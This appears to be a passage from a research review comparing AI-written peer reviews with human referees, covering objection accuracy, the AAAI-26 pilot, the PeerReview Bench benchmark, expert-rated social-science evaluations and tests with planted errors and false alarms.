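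One of the papers claimed that a new method for simulating atoms needed a thousand times less training data than an older one. The researchers had trained the new method on 133 examples and the older one on 133,500. All three AI critics objected to this comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 asked for results from both methods across a range of training-set sizes, and Gemini 3.0 Pro asked for the older method to be trained on the same 133 examples. GPT-5.2 objected that near-identical simulation frames might have appeared in both the training data and the test data. The scientist who rated the paper complained that the three had raised very similar points and would miss much of what a human referee had raised. The complaint about similarity is right for Claude and Gemini, whose requests are nearly the same. GPT-5.2's objection concerns a different flaw, so under Kim and colleagues' definition it has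 the same target as the others but makes a different criticism. Scientists may therefore have perceived somewhat more repetition than the strict measure suggests.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how many objections a paper would receive from panels with different mixtures of referees and AI critics. The table gives the average per paper. An objection is unique if no other referee or AI critic on the panel raised it.

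| Panel | All objections | Failing at least one test | Unique | Unique and passing all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three referees | 25.8 | 14.6 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Two referees, one AI critic | 21.4 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| One referee, two AI critics | 17.1 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Three AI critics | 12.7 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

When an AI critic replaced one of three referees, authors received no fewer unique, high-quality objections and about three fewer poor ones. With three AI critics, the number of unique, high-quality objections fell by more than half. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend a panel of two referees and one AI critic to journals that want to maintain the quality of their reviews while giving authors less to read.

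The last column exaggerates how much worse the all-AI panel is, because an objection that two critics share counts as zero instead of one. Per paper, the three AI critics raised 7.5 objections that passed all three tests and the three referees raised 11.2, including repeats (the first column minus the second). Counting each shared objection once would leave four or five good objections from the AI critics and six to eight from the referees. This estimate is rough because it assumes that good objections were shared only with other good ones. An objection that three critics raise separately is more likely to be important, so someone looking for the most serious problem in a document may not mind the repetition.

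Each model reviewed each paper only once, so the study cannot show whether a second run of GPT-5.2 would have added less than a first run of Claude. A later section on overlap among AI critics covers studies that address this question by running one model several times.

### Judging severity by the wrong standard

The scientists could also write optional comments. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about the AI critics' weaknesses into 16 kinds and 132 about their strengths into 6. Because commenting was optional, the counts reflect what scientists thought worth mentioning, not how often each fault occurred. All the sorted comments were about AI critics, so they do not show that human referees lack these weaknesses, although Kim and colleagues say humans do not share them.

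The scientists' most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI critics ignored what a field accepts as normal. For example, GPT-5.2 demanded that a CERN experiment publish its internal analysis files. In most of these cases the objection was accurate but too severe. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of farming and wildlife for making global projections from weak models, in which farm yields and the other measured factors explained between 5% and 36% of the variation in biodiversity. The ecologist who checked this objection called 36% impressive and thought the AI did not understand how hard ecology is. In electrochemistry, Claude complained about a measure of how much of the electric current goes into making the desired product. A chemist replied that researchers who use electricity to make organic compounds give that measure little weight.

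Referees learn their field's standards, which are often unwritten, from years of reading and reviewing papers. An AI critic that lacks them seems to fall back on general rules about sample sizes, reproducibility and testing on independent data, and so treats an ordinary limitation as a serious flaw. This is consistent with the AI critics' high significance scores, because a scientist could give an objection the top score if dealing with it would improve the paper and still think the critic had overstated it.

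However, a field's norms are not always a good defence. One rater conceded that a fault Gemini 3.0 Pro had found was "unfortunately, still common" in physics. Another dismissed a criticism of a toxicology paper because it would apply to nearly every laboratory study that informs policy in that area. These replies are reasonable for a referee, who judges a paper by the standards of its field. But someone using the paper to set policy needs to know whether its conclusions are reliable, and a weakness that every study shares still makes them less reliable. The ecologist's reply shows that 36% is good for the field, but it does not make the projections of species loss more certain or address the models that explained only 5%. AI objections that don't account for a field's norms can sometimes be useful to such a reader, although many of them will be complaints that nobody can act on.

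In 46 related comments, raters complained that the AI critics made unreasonable demands. Claude objected that a study of psychiatric disorders had used maps of gene activity from healthy brains. The rater agreed that this was a limitation but said the authors could not realistically do anything about it. GPT-5.2 asked an experimental physics group for a complete, reproducible fitting procedure. The rater noted that the group had already shared its data and averaged repeated measurements, and asked what else the authors could do. Another 24 comments were about vague or long-winded reviews. GPT-5.2 opened its review of a paper on a very powerful MRI scanner with what the rater described as six paragraphs on biological effects, although the paper was mainly about the scanner's engineering.

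### Claims that something is missing

In 37 comments, scientists reported that an AI critic had said something was missing from a paper that contained it. For example, Claude claimed that the air-pollution paper lacked a correction, and Gemini 3.0 Pro objected that the MRI paper did not describe its imaging methods. The MRI paper described them at the start of its methods section, but without a separate subheading.

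Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the models' limited working memory. The AI critics read all their material in one long session, and when the session became too long, the software replaced earlier parts with a summary that could omit details. This may explain the pollution case, since Claude Opus 4.5 could hold only 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. It fits the MRI case less well, because Gemini could hold about five times as much and seems to have gone wrong by searching for a heading.

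Some objections were only partly wrong. One from GPT-5.2 was that researchers had tested a tool for finding large genetic differences on the same group of people whose data they had used to train it. The rater agreed but said that the researchers' tests on other organisms partly made up for this.

Nine comments concerned a flaw in the study's design. The AI critics reviewed old manuscripts with access to newer research, and they sometimes used that research to criticize the manuscripts. For example, Claude cited a 2024 study against a 2022 manuscript on simulating electrons. The rater thought the claims were fine but marked the objection as incorrect because the authors could not have known about later work. This problem would not arise with new manuscripts, so the AI critics' correctness on them might be slightly higher than 82% to 86%.

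### Statistics and code

Scientists most often praised the AI critics for their attention to statistics and methods (45 comments). One paper used a statistical test to compare deaths during heatwaves and cold spells before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Claude objected that the test relied on very few events, for instance about 12 heatwaves in one period and 10 in the other. The rater added that the test treated regions affected by the same event as independent, and noted that no referee had criticised it. Gemini raised a deeper objection to the same paper, that the pandemic may already have killed many of the frailest people, leaving a hardier population and distorting the estimates of deaths from heat and cold. The rater considered this one of the most insightful criticisms in all the reviews, because it suggested an error in the opposite direction from the one the paper emphasised.

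Another 28 comments praised the AI critics for reading code. Referees could have done this too, but it takes a long time, and one scientist who checked a code-based objection admitted that they don't regularly read code when reviewing. In a paper on predicting which proteins interact, Gemini found that the program had added its own predictions about the test cases to the data it later used to make the final predictions. This leak could make the method look better than it was. The rater confirmed the leak from the code and found another error in a related file.

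The most serious objection concerned a wireless patch for monitoring health. The authors claimed that it measured vibrations 800 times a second, but Gemini found that their code paused for half a second between measurements, which allows about two per second. The rater added that, according to a comment in the code, the pause was there to avoid clogging the connection. The rater wrote that if the authors had used the published code, the paper's core data were wrong, and they might have taken the measurements over a wire. This is the study's clearest example of an objection that would have been decisive, and the rater doubted that a human referee would have opened the raw code to find it. The objection assumes that the authors published the right version of the code, which only they could confirm.

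In another 27 comments, raters praised objections that depended on specialist knowledge, which suggests that the AI critics' weakness is not simply ignorance of the field. GPT-5.2 objected that a chemistry paper claimed to control the three-dimensional arrangement of the molecules produced without reporting the proportions of the different arrangements. The rater agreed that this mattered for at least one compound and noted that the referees had missed it. The AI critics seem to have been strong on technical terms and methods but weaker at judging which departures from ideal practice specialists tolerate.

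### Benchmark scores for later models

To test later models without hiring scientists again, Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench from 78 of the 82 papers. They left out the other four because none of the referees' objections to them had passed all three tests. Recall is the share of the referees' passing objections that the AI critic also raises, and precision is the share of the AI critic's own objections that a model judge passes on all three tests. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. The table gives scores for seven of the twelve models and, where available, the share of their objections that scientists passed in the original study.

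| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Passed by scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9 | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4 | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1 | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | 13.9% | 22.6 | – |

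Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.5, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than their predecessors because they raised fewer of the referees' objections. For GPT-5.4, at least, this may reflect caution more than ability, since its recall rose to 42.3% and its F1 to 58.6 when the limit was 15 objections. A limit of five also restricts recall directly, because an average paper has ten passing objections from referees, and five objections cannot match them all unless some of the ten repeat one another.

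The precision scores are much less reliable than the scientists' ratings. The model judge passed 88.9% of GPT-5.2's objections, whereas scientists had passed 60.0%. The difference is 22 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro, so the judge's leniency also changes how far apart the models appear to be. Kim and colleagues generated new reviews for the benchmark, but that is unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's 29-point gap. Some of the gap probably comes from the judge's instructions, which were to treat any criticism that would genuinely help the paper as significant and to accept the evidence if a reader could verify the claim.

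Kim and colleagues justify using a model judge by showing that it agrees with a scientist about as often as a second scientist does. On correctness, the three judges they tested matched the first scientist on 82% to 88% of objections. But a judge that called every objection correct would have matched on at least 82%, because most objections are correct. It is more useful to test whether the judge catches incorrect objections. GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 objections that both scientists had rejected, and AI critics had written 10 of those 13. It tended to accept claims made in precise technical language without checking them. It also rejected Gemini's discovery about the wireless patch, which both scientists had accepted, because the published code might not be the code used in the experiment.

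The same caution applies to the review service that Kim and colleagues built and compared with two rivals. The project's web page, CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, reports a precision of 95.5% for the service, compared with about 60% for the rivals, "while producing fewer review items", at 4.7 per paper. But the version of the service with 95.5% precision averaged 7.4 objections per paper, and the version that averaged 4.7 had a precision of 71.5%.

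The newest models with published scores on the benchmark date from the first half of 2026, and their developers have since replaced them. Newer versions did not reliably score higher than older ones, so the scores give little basis for predicting how current models would do.

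## Comparisons of whole reviews

The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues rated objections one at a time. In most other comparisons of AI critics with experts, judges assess the whole review. This is closer to how an author or editor reads a review, and it takes less work because judges don't have to check every claim. But a single rating also reflects the review's length, organisation and tone. For example, one review of a drug trial might list twelve correct but small problems under clear headings, while another says in three sentences that the patients knew which treatment they were getting, which could explain the whole effect. A judge rating thoroughness would prefer the first review, although the second contains the more important objection.

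### Paid reviewers at Harvard against Claude

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science compared AI reviews with those from their own service, rapidPeer, which pays academics for double-blind reviews of drafts before they are submitted to a journal. Times Higher Education reports that they took 134 rapidPeer reviews, covering 124 papers from 2019 to 2026, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a review to pair with each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the pairs using rapidPeer's criteria and preferred the AI review every time. Three former editors of leading journals judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of cases. The AI reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas, including methods, theory and framing.

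This result deserves to be taken seriously, partly because the human reviewers were well paid and so probably took more care than overworked volunteers would. King and Worthington also had little to gain from it, since King says they had expected to find a justification for human reviewing and will now have to change their service. Ten pairs is a small sample, but if each editor judged all ten, 87% is 26 of 30 judgements, while editors with no preference would have chosen the AI review about 15 times.

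Musgrave, a scholar of international relations, criticised the study in a newsletter. The judges never saw the papers, so they could compare how the reviews read but not check whether they were right. King and Worthington acknowledge that models tend to prefer AI-written text, but they ran no placebo test to separate the effect of style from that of substance. The judges also scored the reviews against a fixed rubric, whereas a good referee picks out the few points that matter most. Musgrave adds that the sample is far too small to support the claim that AI "dominates" human reviewing. King and Worthington do not appear to have replied publicly.

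Withholding the papers is probably the most serious of these problems. In the study by Kim and colleagues, AI critics were wrong about twice as often as the best referee, and King and Worthington's judges had no way to notice such errors. The missing placebo test would be easy to run. King and Worthington could have a model rewrite all the reviews in one style without adding objections, as Si and colleagues did with research ideas, and see how much of the AI reviews' lead remains.

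GPT-5.5's unanimous verdict adds little to the editors' judgements. It was grading the work of Claude, another company's model, but the two may still have similar preferences. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, cite a finding by Vasu and colleagues that AI reviewers favour confident writing over substance. Judges of any kind may also favour whichever review they read first, so a careful comparison shows each pair in both orders. A model's preference for AI-written text cannot explain why three human editors agreed with it, but a long, fluent and well-organised review can impress editors too.

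Judges who had read the papers rated AI reviews less favorably. According to CMU's project page, the scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues rated Claude Opus 4.5's review at least as good as the best referee's in 32.1% of cases, compared with 30.3% for Gemini 3.0 Pro's and 48.6% for GPT-5.2's. But Claude's individual objections passed the scientists' three tests slightly more often than the best referee's. The whole-review ratings probably reflect how many good objections a review contains, and the AI critics could raise only five. The comparison with King and Worthington's result is also loose because the best of several referees is harder to match than a single reviewer, and because King and Worthington may have used a newer Claude model.

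Musgrave also tried the method by having Claude Opus 5.5, a more powerful model than those in the study, review King and Worthington's paper. The review confirmed and extended Musgrave's own doubts, including the concern that the paper's conclusions went further than its evidence. This is one case, and Musgrave was already critical of the paper, but the model did challenge its central claim.

King and Worthington suggest that some journals could stop using human reviews by default. An editor would read the paper, an AI review that the author had generated with the journal's official prompt, and the author's response, and would ask for a human review only if necessary. A preference for AI reviews only weakly supports this policy, because it does not show how often they miss a problem that should stop publication. King and Worthington warn that AI reviews could push research towards conventional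 arguments. If a journal used the same prompt for every paper, the prompt's blind spots would affect all of them.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest trial took place at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). All 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) built the system and describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. A model examined each paper in five stages, covering its framing of the problem, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. The model could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. The whole process took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI paid as a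 sponsor. The AI reviews did not include scores or recommendations.

Biswas and colleagues then invited authors and members of the conference committee to rate individual reviews, both human and AI. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The table shows their five largest leads and the three criteria on which they did worse.

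| Criterion | Lead of AI reviews over human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |
| Not containing technical errors | −0.22 |
| Not making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |

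The AI reviews therefore did worse on the criteria closest to correctness and on keeping small problems in proportion. Unlike King and Worthington's editors, these respondents had written the reviewed papers or were helping to assess them, so they could notice when a criticism was false.

The sizes of the leads are less certain than one might expect from 5,834 responses. About 65% of the responses about human reviews came from authors, but only 29% of those about AI reviews did. An overall average therefore compares mostly authors' opinions of human reviews with mostly committee members' opinions of AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues report that the preference for AI was stronger among authors than among committee members, which suggests that both groups had it and that the mix of respondents does not fully explain it. Authors may also have resented human reviewers for giving low scores, whereas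 the AI reviews gave no scores. The 575 responses from authors about AI reviews cover at most 2.5% of the papers, and people with strong opinions are more likely to answer a voluntary survey.

Other questions were only about the AI reviews. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed. A similar share, 49.4%, agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Authors were split on whether the AI raised important points that the human reviewers left out (34.4% agreed and 37.6% disagreed).

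Only 13.8% of respondents said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. This is the survey's closest measure of whether an objection was decisive, but Biswas and colleagues did not ask the same question about human reviews. Reviewers often form an opinion before they read anyone else's, so another human review might not have changed many minds either.

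The written comments are consistent with the ratings. In 320 usable comments, the most frequent complaint about the AI reviews was weak judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Nitpicking and excessive length were also among the most common complaints. The most frequent praise was that the reviews turned criticisms into specific suggestions for revision. Respondents found the system weak on significance even though it had a separate stage for assessing it, with web search, so asking a model to consider significance does not seem to be enough.

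### Expert evaluations of social science

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, and publishes their reports without accepting or rejecting the papers. Each paper usually has two evaluators, who write a critique and rate the paper on seven criteria, each as a percentile among serious recent work in the same area. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, the same rubric and the PDF of each paper in a single prompt. The model had to write an assessment of about 1,000 words before choosing its scores.

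The table shows the rank correlation between ratings, which is 1 if two raters put the papers in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The second column compares two experts, and the third compares GPT-5 Pro with the experts' average, on 45 papers.

| Criterion | Two experts | GPT-5 Pro and experts' average | GPT-5 Pro's average score minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 | +6.4 |
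| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | +4.0 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 | +4.5 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 | +7.9 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 | +9.6 |
| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 | −17.0 |
| Relevance to global priorities | 0.13 | 0.43 | +6.1 |

The comparison between the second and third columns is biased towards the model, because an average of two experts is less noisy than one expert and so easier to agree with. Klotzbücher and colleagues correct for this in the overall rating, which lowers the model's correlation from 0.52 to 0.44, almost the same as between two experts. The same correction would put the model at about 0.45 for methods, still above the experts, and at about 0.33 for claims and evidence, below them. With so few papers, most of these differences could be due to chance. The confidence interval for the correlation between two experts' overall ratings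 runs from 0.13 to 0.66.

GPT-5 Pro looks worse on Pearson's correlation, which reflects the size of the scores as well as their order. For the overall rating, the correlation was 0.57 between two experts but only 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average. A few unusual papers can change this figure a lot, but it fits another pattern that Klotzbücher and colleagues describe. GPT-5 Pro's ratings were closer to the middle of the scale, so when experts rated a paper very harshly or very highly, the model usually did not. It was also more generous than the experts on every criterion except open science. The model's score is least informative for papers that experts rate harshly, which matter most to somebody checking whether a document has a serious flaw.

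Two people can give a paper the same score for entirely different reasons. Klotzbücher and colleagues therefore asked GPT-5.2 Pro, a later model, for a ranked list of the most important problems in each of 14 papers and compared the lists with the experts' concerns. On some papers the model raised nearly all the concerns that the experts shared. On others it missed key ones or raised issues that the experts had not. In their conclusions, Klotzbücher and colleagues also mention generic criticisms as a weakness.

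GPT-5.2 Pro also judged which of the problems it had raised matched the experts', and it counted a concern as covered if the match scored at least 30%. This standard is lenient, so the misses are more convincing than the matches. Klotzbücher and colleagues are checking the matches by hand and say that preliminary results are consistent with the model's judgments.

The model may have learned about some of the evaluations during training, because The Unjournal had already published them. In *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025) planned to rule this out by testing on papers whose evaluations were not yet public. The 2026 paper still lists that test as future work.

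How authors act on a review would measure its value more directly than a rating would. Klotzbücher and colleagues tracked 57 of The Unjournal's evaluations and found that 16 papers received formal author responses and at least 5 showed clear signs of substantial revision. They have no equivalent count for the model's reviews.

### What AI and human reviews emphasise

*Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compares the content of human reviews of 11,560 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2025 with that of reviews by Gemma 3, an open Google model small enough to run on a university's own computers. A model labelled every weakness by its subject and by how it was argued. It counted a weakness as higher-order if it concerned a paper's concepts, contribution, assumptions, significance or acknowledgement of its own limits, rather than missing facts or faulty procedures.

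On average, 45.1% of the weaknesses in human reviews were higher-order, compared with 37.9% in Gemma's. Gemma scored higher on depth of argument (1.75 compared with 1.58 on a scale from 1 to 5) because it more often stated why an observation was a problem. A weakness can therefore be well argued but minor. Gemma also did the labelling in the main analysis, and Yang and colleagues found only moderate agreement when they checked 150 of its weakness labels by hand. Most of the differences went the same way when they used a different model to write or label the reviews.

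Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told Gemma to focus on what experts care about, such as the importance of the problem and whether the evidence supports the claims. On a sample of 600 papers, the share of higher-order weaknesses rose only from 37.7% to 40.6%, compared with 44.6% for humans. The score for depth of argument rose from 1.77 to 2.96, far above the human score of 1.58. A judge comparing whole reviews might well have preferred the new ones because they looked much more expert, even though the choice of problems had changed only a little.

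Although a smaller share of the weaknesses Gemma listed were higher-order, it listed more of them per review. Gemma listed about 13.5 weaknesses per review and a human reviewer about 6.9, so multiplying by the shares gives roughly five higher-order weaknesses in each Gemma review and three in each human one. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the weaknesses were correct, so some of Gemma's five may have been false. A reader would also have to pick them out from more than eight lesser points.

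Several studies have found that models say less than human reviewers about a paper's place in its field. Li, Zhao and Sun (2026) had GPT-5, Qwen-Plus and Gemini 2.5 Pro review 763 biotechnology preprints, 398 of which had public human reviews. The models strongly emphasised experimental design and statistics, but were less likely than humans to criticise how a paper was positioned or to ask for more citations. They were also more lenient on 12 grant proposals that Li and colleagues supplied, with ratings clustered between 3.2 and 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with a human average of 2.5. Twelve proposals are too few to be conclusive, but the gap is large, and GPT-5 Pro also rated the social-science papers generously.

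*Beyond Imitation* (2026) finds that human reviewers criticise novelty more than models do. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compares 12 models with human reviewers. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than the human reviewers did, and they more often asked whether a paper gave enough detail for others to repeat the work. A model's emphasis also depends on its instructions. The AAAI system had a separate stage for presentation, and respondents preferred its suggestions on presentation to those of human reviewers.

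Ghosh and colleagues gave four recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, papers with at least 15 pages of appendices and a one-line request for a conference-style review. On papers submitted to ICLR 2027, 62% of the weaknesses the models raised drew on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from 2020 to 2023. The models almost never criticised the opening pages, where a paper explains its problem and why it matters, but human reviewers often did. GPT-5, an earlier model, drew on the appendix for less than 30% of the weaknesses it raised, so the newer models' ability to read a long document in full seems to have strengthened the tendency to draw on appendices.

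The 62% figure overstates how much of the criticism concerned side issues. Ghosh and colleagues counted a weakness if any of its evidence came from the appendix, and only 14% of the models' weaknesses came from the appendix alone. An objection that the appendix contradicts a claim in the main text could be important. The papers in the human comparison also only had to have 10 pages of appendices, so their reviewers had less appendix material to criticise. The neglect of the opening pages is more worrying, because an objection to the problem itself can make the rest of a paper irrelevant.

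Despite using different models, fields and methods, these studies consistently found that AI reviews commented less on novelty, positioning or the framing of the problem. The AAAI respondents made a similar complaint. This is better evidence about depth than any of the preference ratings, but it shows only how often models raise such objections, not how good the objections are.

Human reviews are also becoming a less reliable standard of comparison. Ghosh and colleagues found that 6.06% of the weaknesses in ICLR's human reviews drew on the appendix in 2024, 11.27% in 2025 and 27.60% in 2026, after the newest models came out. They conclude that reviewers were using AI tools that read appendices, rather than reading them more closely themselves, so they took their human baseline from reviews written before 2024. Yang and colleagues used reviews from ICLR 2025. If some of those reviewers had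 help from a model, the real differences between human and AI criticism may be larger than the ones they measured.

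## Tests with known errors

As more reviewers use AI to write their reviews, a model's agreement with them becomes weaker evidence that the model is right. Tests with known errors avoid this problem because the answer key does not come from a reviewer. Researchers insert flaws into a sound document, or pick a document with a confirmed flaw, and count how many a critic finds. The methods in the earlier sections all rely on an expert's taste to score an objection.

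Researchers also have to test the critic on sound documents, because a critic that objected to every sentence would find every planted error. A high detection rate therefore means little without a count of false alarms. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, for example, Furtmann and Gerard prepared ten extracts from clinical research methods with one major flaw each and ten sound ones.

### The 2008 experiment with human reviewers

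*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed how well 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, found errors in three reports of randomised trials. The team took real published reports, removed the authors' names and other identifying details, and then added errors (*A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*). Each report contained nine major and five minor errors, and between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each one, according to the essay *Keep calm and carry on*.

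Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first report. Some then received training, at a workshop or from a self-study package, but it helped very little. The averages for the next two reports were 2.71 and 3.0. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a procedure for assigning patients that could favour one treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a report had spotted this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues warned editors not to assume that reviewers will catch most major errors, particularly errors about a study's context.

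### Repeating the experiment with models

In 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave the same three reports to 15 language models with no special training in assessing medical papers. The team reported the results in a preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. According to Geekweek, a Polish technology news site that summarises the preprint and a report on it in *Science*, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors and the 2008 reviewers found 27%. GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, GPT-6 Luna found 86%, and the weakest model found more than half. The models' average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

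The 27% figure is slightly lower than the reviewers' averages for major errors, which work out to 29% to 33%. Rust's team may have included the minor errors or averaged the results differently. The ranking of the best models means little. The three reports contain only 27 major errors, so if the team counted just those, the difference between 96% and 94% is less than one error.

The main objection is that the reviewers and the models had different tasks. Nobody had asked the reviewers to list every error, and a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection and stop. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies peer review, told *Science* that the comparison is somewhat unfair because a model does not stop looking. This is a good reason to distrust the size of the gap, but it cannot explain all of it, because the reviewers who did not recommend rejection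 had no fatal flaw to stop at and still found fewer errors than those who recommended it.

The comparison is also between one model and one reviewer, while journals usually ask two or three people to review a paper. If three reviewers each found 27% of the errors independently, together they would find about 61%. The real figure would be lower because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors. A human panel would therefore probably do about as well as the weakest of the 15 models, but much worse than the best.

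The human results also come from reviews that are more than twenty years old, written for a trial of reviewer training that Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. The models learned from later guidance on how to run and report trials, some of which was not in general use when those reviews were written. Reviewers today might do better than those in the experiment.

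Finally, the models may have seen the original reports during training. A model that remembers the published version could notice a change without understanding why it matters, and it may also have read articles describing the experiment. To check, Rust's team repeated the exercise without internet access on 58 trials from 2026, most of which appeared after the models' training had ended. The best result was 99%, while models that anyone can download found 66% to 89% of the errors. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain the models' success, though some details of a trial are often public before its results are. Geekweek reports no human score for these newer trials, so the models can't be compared with reviewers on them.

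These objections do not overturn the main result. The best models now almost certainly find more errors of this kind than a typical reviewer does. Clinical trials suit them well because trials follow strict, widely published rules, and many errors are violations of those rules. A year earlier, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested models on a standard checklist for reporting trials and concluded that they could not reliably detect omissions or flaws in method. That conclusion no longer holds for the strongest models, though the two tests differ too much to measure the improvement.

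### Errors in numbers, mathematics and citations

Most documents do not have a rulebook as detailed as the one for clinical trials. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested models on 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, all newer than the models' training data. They used a model to insert 357 errors of four kinds. Citation errors misreport what another paper found, numerical errors make numbers inconsistent, and mathematical errors change an equation. General errors range from typos to an abstract that contradicts the rest of the paper. Each kind included subtle, clear and blatant errors. For example, a subtle citation error slightly changes a quoted value, while a blatant one reverses the cited paper's conclusion.

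Each model was tested with two prompts. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one had 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The table shows the share of planted errors that each critic found. Skepthical is a reviewing system that Zubeldia and colleagues built from several companies' models.

| Critic | Citations (astrophysics) | Numbers (astrophysics) | Mathematics (astrophysics) | General (astrophysics) | All astrophysics errors | All machine-learning errors |
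|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22% | 80% | 74% | 67% | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9% | 56% | 33% | 49% | 37% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4% | 13% | 2% | 27% | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 37% | 51% |
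| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% | 77% |

With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many astrophysics errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the share of errors that "AI" finds means little unless the model and prompt are specified. The long prompt tripled Gemini's score. A much shorter version of the long prompt brought GPT-5.5 to 69% on astrophysics, almost level with Skepthical, which suggests that clear instructions can achieve much of what a complicated system does.

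Instructions also determined whether a model used its tools. Zubeldia and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets the model open files and run code. With the short prompt, the model read the paper, wrote its review without running any code and found 29% of the astrophysics errors. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check calculations and found 61%. It never opened the cited papers, although it could have. Skepthical always retrieves them and found 47% of the astrophysics citation errors, compared with 27% for Claude Code.

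Retrieval made no such difference in machine learning, where Claude Code found 60% of the citation errors and Skepthical 53%. The models seem to recall that field's literature better, and general knowledge could reveal more of its planted citation errors (14 of 45, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics), such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper.

The scores call for some caution because three model judges decided whether each review had identified the planted error, and a person checked their decisions for only one paper. Skepthical is also the researchers' own system, and it makes more model calls than the systems it was compared with. Newer versions of the three models tested have since been released, so the scores probably understate what the strongest models can do now.

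Training on human reviews does not appear to make up for a model's limited ability. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences, found 1.1% of the astrophysics errors and 1.7% of the machine-learning errors.

### False alarms

Geekweek reports that the models in Rust's experiment found faults in 14% to 29% of cases with unaltered text, but it does not explain what a case is. If a case is a whole paper, most sound papers would receive no objections, but if it is one item on a list of possible errors, a reader might have to dismiss several false objections to each paper.

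Even on the more favourable reading, false alarms matter a great deal when serious errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 papers contain a serious error, and a critic detects 96% of these errors but raises a false alarm on 20% of the sound papers. It would correctly flag nine or ten papers and wrongly flag 18, so only about a third of its warnings would be right. The critic would still be useful if an expert could check each warning quickly.

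Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms as the share of a critic's objections to unaltered papers that were clearly false. In astrophysics, this share was below 9% for every system except two small open models, including OpenReviewer-8B. In machine learning, the three models with the long prompt had higher rates, from 11.5% to 22.7%. These percentages cannot be compared with Geekweek's, which are shares of cases rather than objections.

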